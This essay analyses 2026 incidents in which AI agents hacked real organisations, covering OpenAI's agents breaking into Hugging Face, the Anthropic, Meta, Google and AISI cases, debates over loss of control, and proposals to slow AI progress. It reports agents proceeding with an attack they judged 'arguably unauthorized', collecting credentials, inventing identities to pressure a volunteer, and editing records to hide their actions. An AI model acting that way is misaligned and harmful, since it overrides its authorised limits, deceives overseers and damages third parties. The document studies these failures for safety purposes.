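About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. They divided up the work but at times got in each other's way. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over the same problem until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part.

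The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used accounts on four other services, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

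Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used a model with downloadable weights instead.

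Most of this account depends on what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI invited outside investigators but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators worked on site for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

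### Similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They had been told that they had no internet access, so they mostly treated real targets as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, while the newest model stopped.

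Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, also after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model changed the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta has not named the company or said whether the model exposed any data (eSecurity Planet, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). In September Google disclosed that Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies in May (Millar, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, 2026).

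Another case comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of its first alert. It found no resulting harm, but it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

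### How serious were these incidents?

All of these cases are deviations, the lowest of three grades on the scale of Stix and colleagues. Nobody has published a full estimate of the costs, but nothing disclosed so far comes near $1.4 billion, and people contained each incident.

The Hugging Face break-in was harder to contain than the other cases or the coding agent that wiped a database. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the affected service in early July, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI took ten days after the 19 July alert to find the last running copy of the research model.

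Whether this was a "loss of control" depends on the definition. It does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, since OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. It arguably meets the European Code of Practice's, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents for at least ten days. The company could still have switched them off, but the people with the authority to do so did not know they had a reason to. So a developer has lost control of a system for a while in the everyday sense, but none is known to have lost it in the sense the argument is about.

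The grading also has legal consequences. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), California and New York require large developers to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore did not have to report this one.

### Misaligned models, poor security or careless management?

Many safety researchers regard the incident mainly as a failure of alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked in an interview with Booth what people should expect of far more powerful systems if developers cannot contain one at this level. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Similarly, Amodei argues for slowing down partly because he thinks AI is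 already misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe and lacks only the ability.

The best support for this reading comes from OpenAI's review of a training run that had contributed to the research model. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had rewarded them for it. A stronger barrier would have contained the agents without removing the habit. But OpenAI had told these agents to hack and had switched off its usual safeguards, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the same model would do on ordinary tasks.

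Security specialists were less impressed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that researchers found the attack conspicuous, reliant on old techniques and stoppable. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said "the front door was left open" on some of the accounts the agents had used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the attack's novelty to the attacker's speed and autonomy, and recommends familiar remedies such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment had never been truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often have no physical connection to the internet.

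OpenAI's full account, published a month after Constantin's article, makes the attack look more skilful. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws, some in another company's software that OpenAI ran on its own network and others in Hugging Face's systems. But the account also supports the security specialists. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but had not switched them on for this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test.

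Both results come with reservations. OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If half of 1,200 agents would attack without those protections, about six still would with them, and in July a single agent's message was enough to draw in others. Known precautions would still probably have prevented this incident. But even if they had actually prevented it, that would not answer Hobbhahn's question of whether they will also contain a more capable model.

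Nguyen and colleagues mainly ask who should answer for what happened. They object to words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" because these direct attention to the model and away from the managers who set its goals and limits. As evidence, they cite a 64-day period in which OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised behaviour, received alerts, decided that the test need not stop, and restarted it three days before the break-in began. They find no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. This matters in practice because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident.

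They are right that OpenAI made the decisions, but their argument proves less about the model than they suggest. They write that outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", which is true of everything a model does, wanted or unwanted. The difficulty for developers is that their decisions produce behaviour they did not choose. Even if OpenAI is responsible for that behaviour, it is still useful to know that the model is prone to it.

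The neuroscientist Anil Seth criticized how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the incident in a very widely read account. Patel wrote of three "secret AI civilizations" whose agents felt excitement and died for the group. Seth argued that agents are software, feel nothing and cannot die. He thought that describing them as if they could feel or die would distract people from the lax testing that let the break-in happen, and mislead them about why the agents acted as they did. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted most of Seth's reply and agreed with it.

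This is a useful correction to Patel, and Seth doesn't dispute the facts, since he accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". But he goes too far when he writes that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. Nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face. That behaviour came from training, which is why OpenAI needed a long investigation to explain it.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about

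"AI as Normal Technology" (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) argued that people could keep AI under control by limiting what it can access, whether or not anyone solved alignment. The July incident directly tested that view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that tries to find a position between the safety researchers and the security specialists.

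They agree with the specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They also reject the idea that an agent outside its limits is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each. The urgent danger is cyberattack, because an agent can carry one out entirely by itself. But they do not think old security methods are enough. They consider controlling agents an unsolved problem that will stay manageable only if companies keep investing as the agents improve. They want that money to go into better research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run, and they expect an extra dollar to do more there than in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

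They list three mistakes in their earlier work. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so the speed of its progress in hacking surprised them.

The first two admissions weaken their 2025 argument more than the essay acknowledges. That argument relied partly on systems having to earn trust on minor tasks first. No customer had given OpenAI's research model any work, or ever would have. It did its damage during the test meant to show what it could do. If a test can cause harm, developers have to limit a system's access before anyone knows what those limits must withstand.

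Kapoor and Narayanan also think much of their view has held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis, the expectation that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still fairly harmless. The agents in these incidents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, but the public reaction was still fierce.

The recent cases only partly support this. The harm was small and the behaviour was discovered, but some of it went undetected for weeks, even though the agents made no great effort to hide. OpenAI's staff saw signs in late May but did not grasp their importance until July. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed.

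### How good is the experimental evidence?

Incidents come to light by chance and have no control group, so experiments should in principle be better evidence. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 of them, covering eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They asked three questions about each:

- *Construct validity*: does the experiment measure the property at all?
- *Content validity*: does it cover the whole of the property?
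- *External validity*: would the result hold outside the experiment?

One of the 19 studies illustrates all three. Researchers put 16 models into staged crises where each faced shutdown, and many acted to prevent it. But some models reasoned about what was good for their organisation, which is not clearly self-preservation. The study covered only sudden threats, not quieter behaviour such as gathering resources in advance. And there are few real situations where a model can keep running only by doing harm.

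Three raters scored each study on each question as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" score made the evidence "speculative". If most scores were doubtful, the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supported it. A property could be rated "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" only if most scores were reasonable. Some studies covered more than one property, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 19.

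| Property | Studies | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Mostly programming and other technical tasks |
| Copying itself elsewhere | 2 | Speculative | One study for, one against |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been merely inconsistent |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Cooperative volunteers in controlled settings |
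| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or leading instructions |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Staged crises with few choices |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Hard to separate from memorisation |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Researchers often steered the models towards it |

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, so someone could accept it and put the chance of losing control at 50% or at one in a thousand. They also did not calculate the overall grade from the eight other grades, because nobody knows how the properties combine.

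Situational awareness was the only property to receive a negative verdict. The most rigorous of the six studies found that models failed its tasks. Two others gave weak evidence in favour, but they could not show that the models had worked out their situation, because a model that identifies a well-known test may have seen it in its training data. This is also the only verdict that changes direction with the scoring, from "highly implausible" under stricter scoring to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

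The distinction between working something out and remembering it may not matter much for control, because a model that behaves better because it remembers a test defeats the test just as thoroughly. The verdict is also old, and this is now the least reliable line of the table. Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026, but they stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and assessed models released up to the middle of that year. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that leading models had begun to distinguish tests from real use reliably.

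The ratings may be biased in either direction. All three raters have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Even so, they rated no property higher than "weakly plausible". On the other hand, researchers cannot responsibly give a model a real opportunity to copy itself across the internet or deceive the public, so the evidence for the most dangerous properties may stay weak even if the danger is real.

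The incidents of 2026 were more realistic than the experiments, because the targets were real and nobody had asked the agents to go after them. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can pursue a goal over several days and that reward hacking can affect the outside world. The fake identities in AISI's test are evidence of unprompted deception. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. That is close to what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, although the ultimate aim was only to pass a test.

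These incidents don't show how often such behaviour happens. Anthropic found its six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten among 122, or about one in 12. The tests were different and gave different access to the internet, so the gap mostly reflects their setup. The incidents also add little to the evidence for self-preservation. OpenAI blames the break-in on cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It does not list resistance to being switched off, and Anthropic reports no case in which Claude copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape.

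## Does gradual deployment leave time to correct mistakes?

Engineers have made most technologies safer by using them and fixing what goes wrong. Gradual deployment applies this method to AI in small releases. Someone who trusts this process can accept that developers do not fully understand their models and that training often goes wrong, and still expect people to stay in control. The process works only if faults show up while they are minor and developers have fixes ready before the next large step.

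### Two reasons to expect enough time

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than people, would be safer than a sudden one because people, lawmakers and institutions could see what each system did and adapt to it. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI explained that it used to think of AGI as a single moment, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with great caution in 2019. It had since come to see AGI as one point in a continuous series of systems, in which developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

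OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and after it shelved another model, the Astra model that followed had a low cheating rate. Both cases give the argument some support. OpenAI also qualified the argument in 2023, saying it would change its plans if the harms of continuous release, such as speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It added that the leading developers might one day have to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

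Narayanan and Kapoor make a social argument that depends less on developers being careful. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate inventing new methods, such as language models, from turning those methods into useful applications. Adoption comes later, when people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but a hospital has to wait for someone to build and test a medical product, and it then has to retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

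Narayanan and Kapoor find similar caution about software that makes decisions about people. Of about 50 uses they listed, in areas such as crime, insurance and child protection, most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Organisations have reason to be wary. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such products to fail commercially, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

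Their figures for AI itself are old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Hours are a poor measure for agents, since an agent can work all night without taking up anyone's time. Adoption is also very uneven. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier but now produces most of the code at the leading AI developers. These developers are among the organisations that have come to rely on AI fastest, and caution at organisations such as hospitals does not slow them down.

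### When progress outpaces a safeguard

A simple model makes "outpacing" precise. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and developers need *L* months to build a safeguard after somebody notices a fault. By the time the safeguard is ready, the measure has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

| Capability doubles every | Growth if the safeguard takes 3 months | Growth if it takes 12 months | Growth if it takes 24 months |
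|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Faster progress makes slow corrections, such as a new law or a new way of examining models from the inside, much more likely to come too late, but it makes little difference to a software patch that takes a few weeks.

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) says the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The shorter figure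 probably reflects the more recent part of the trend.

Individual readings have become very uncertain because METR had too few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Early in 2026 its estimate of the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Those estimates imply a doubling time of about two months, but the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean hardly any progress. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

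The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR overstates every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

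Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are not always equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth came easily, but leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

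The model leaves out several things that favour the optimists. Developers can build a safeguard that also works on systems more capable than the one that prompted it. If it works on systems up to *m* times as capable, it arrives in time as long as *L* is less than *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *m*. When capability doubles every four months, a safeguard that can handle a fourfold increase may take up to eight months to build. Developers can also start work before a fault appears, or hold back the next system until the repair is ready. And a system that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

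Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It counts time only from when somebody notices the fault, but Anthropic took about three months to discover that one of its AI systems had broken into a real company in April 2026. With a four-month doubling time, adding three months to a year's work raises the growth from eight times to about 13 times. The safeguard may also fail, and the work would then have to start again on a more capable system.

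### Systems that companies use before release

Public releases are a poor guide to the size of the steps in AI capability, because a developer has a new model long before its customers do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During such intervals, staff test the model and, increasingly, use it for the company's own code and research. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so a more careful release would not have helped.

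A company can also deploy a new model internally in small steps, by giving it access to a few projects at first. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI had hoped in 2023 to learn from the reactions of the public, lawmakers and independent researchers, but these groups cannot see a company's internal steps unless the company describes them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

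Internal use also weakens the argument that slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in the laboratory was not directly relevant to those risks. This year's break-ins happened in the laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since admitted that they paid too little attention to dangers during development.

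### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help more with building the next ones. Many people fear that this will make new models arrive faster or improve more each time, until nobody can keep up.

In the doubling model, only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters. If AI made both capability research and safety work twice as fast, capability would grow just as much as before while developers built each safeguard. Recursive self-improvement therefore threatens control only if it speeds up capabilities more than safeguards. It may do so, because training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR's November update found AI weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, which is a large part of safety work, its staff considered none of the designs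 useful. But capability researchers also need judgement, for example to choose what to investigate, so the same weakness may hold them back, while legislatures get little help from AI in either case.

Evidence about the speed-up comes from three companies. One is Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.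 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

As an illustration, suppose the same factors applied to a capability that used to double every four months. At the old pace, it would grow eightfold during the year that a safeguard might take. At 1.4 times that pace, it would grow about 18-fold, and at 1.9 times, about 52-fold. The uncertainty in METR's estimate therefore makes a very large difference to how far a slow safeguard would fall behind. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

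OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

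These reports conflict less than they seem to, because automating part of a job speeds up the whole job by a limited amount. If agents did a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. For the 12% of code changes that Google's AI handled alone, that is about 1.14 times, which would be hard to notice in a year's results. For the 46% reported for OpenAI's agents, it is about 1.85 times. This second figure is too high, since the agents attempted only the tasks that staff chose to give them, and people still had to check the work and wait for experiments to run. But both figures leave out any time that AI saves on work it does together with people.

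In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

AI is probably speeding up research at some leading developers, most likely less than threefold. A runaway process would require each gain to bring the next one sooner, and nobody has shown that this is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that automation would gradually take on more of AI development, with no single moment at which machines took over, and the evidence so far fits that prediction. But even a gradual speed-up leaves less time to correct mistakes.

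### Failures that allow no second attempt

People can correct a mistake only if they are still able to act after it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that they will not be able to after a failure of AI that can overpower humanity. Developers can survive and study the failures of weaker systems, but the methods they work out this way must succeed at the first attempt on the more powerful system, because a failure then may be final. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

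One argument for gradual deployment is that a model just capable enough to escape human control differs very little from one just short of it, so whatever kept the weaker model safe should work on the stronger one. The objection is that behaviour can change sharply even when capability hardly does. For example, a cashier who would steal only if he were certain of getting away with it is honest every day until the security camera breaks, so his long record of honesty gives his employer no warning.

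Most of what happened in 2026 does not match this account. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not wait until they could succeed unnoticed. If more capable systems behave in the same way, people should see failed attempts at serious misbehaviour before a successful one. But Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less on one task when told that it was a test, so at least some bad behaviour already depends on whether a model is told it is being tested. Developers also train models not to repeat the bad behaviour that gets caught, which first removes the attempts that are easiest to detect.

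Some smaller decisions are irreversible too. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but once it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back, even if it finds a fault the next day.

### Why a careful company may not wait

A developer that needs more time can take it, but its rivals may not wait. Amodei says that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that holds back a model for three months could lose its whole lead.

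Two companies may race even if they would both prefer that both slow down, because each could take the lead if the other slowed down and would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Neither will trust a promise it can't check, so an agreement to slow down needs a way to verify that both are keeping to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that industries have often neglected safety to compete, and that regulators know how to stop it. They cite steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in those industries cut corners because other people bore the harm from accidents, and they stopped when the law made them pay for it. These examples suggest that people can correct such a problem, but that the correction may be slow. The United States passed an effective steamboat law only in 1852, after decades of deadly boiler explosions. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their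 analysis, so their argument does not cover competition between governments.

### Handing over control in small steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control through gradual deployment itself, even if no AI system disobeys. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, that need weakens. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to please its citizens, as already happens in some countries where the government relies on oil revenue. The companies could also use their wealth to lobby for rules that favour more automation.

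Each step of a gradual handover would make sense to whoever took it. A firm that hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions to AI every year still makes 35% of its decisions itself after ten years, but only 12% after twenty. It doesn't make a dramatic change in any single year, but by the end it may have few people left who know how to do the work.

Gradual deployment gives people time to correct the faults they notice, but in this scenario there may be no fault to notice. The firm hands more decisions to AI because the earlier ones turned out well. Slower adoption would give people longer to object, but it would not help them recognize when they should. The later stages that Kulveit and colleagues describe are speculative, since people would still own the AI systems and could still vote for limits on them. It is uncertain how effective those powers would be once the economy no longer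 needed human work.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* lists Altman among the leaders who said they supported pacing.

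The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories did not want a pause but wanted the option to slow down later.

In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress straight away. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", he explains why a pause made little sense to him in 2023. The question then, he writes, was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show the relevant faults,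 so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

He gives two reasons for acting now. One is recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar group of agents with no worse aims but more capability could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

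Amodei agrees with the gradualists that people make AI safe by studying the systems they have, but he thinks the systems now change too fast for the lessons to keep up. His case against the 2023 pause is sound for laboratory research but leaves out governance. The pause letter also called for using the time to write safety rules and set up audits, and neither task required a model that could hack. Three years later, Amodei signed a statement that the tools for slowing down did not exist.

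Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, so that others could verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Competition law may hinder the second step because it restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

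Altman replied the same day, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile because it would keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

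Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Whatever the motive for proposing them, outside evaluators at least directly address the problem of trust between rivals.

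### How much time would the new measures gain?

In November, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding. The last principle is pacing the frontier, and here Amodei favours holding back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes that developers can build it safely.

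Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator required it, before using that model to improve the next generation. The delay would apply inside the company, where gradual public release has no effect. Anthropic is trying a shorter, 14-day version. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign that Anthropic is under pressure to reassure investors while keeping up with its rivals.

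The doubling model gives an upper limit on what a wait can achieve. Suppose each new model doubles capability and normally takes four months, and the wait adds its full length to every cycle. Without a wait, capability would grow eightfold during the year it takes to develop a safeguard. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months and reduce that growth to 3.3 times, while a 14-day wait would only reduce it to about 6.5 times. The real effect should be smaller, because staff can continue their research during the wait and use older models to help.

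Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated the effect with a more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a company's models.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
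| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on Lifland's expectation that AI will soon speed up research dramatically. Someone who finds Google DeepMind's October report more typical would expect waiting to make less difference and see less need for it.

Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The delay may still help shorten *L* even if it barely changes *d*. Amodei said it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal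 systems, and the company moved over 100 people to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind these measures. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract the best staff and rivals copy them to compete. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but argues that Anthropic can set the example only by staying near the front, which pushes the others to build more capable systems sooner. He thinks even the best current practice is so far from adequate that spreading it does not make up for this acceleration.

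Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time developers need. Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed. Both men are estimating *L* for systems much more capable than today's, and nobody has found a way to measure it.

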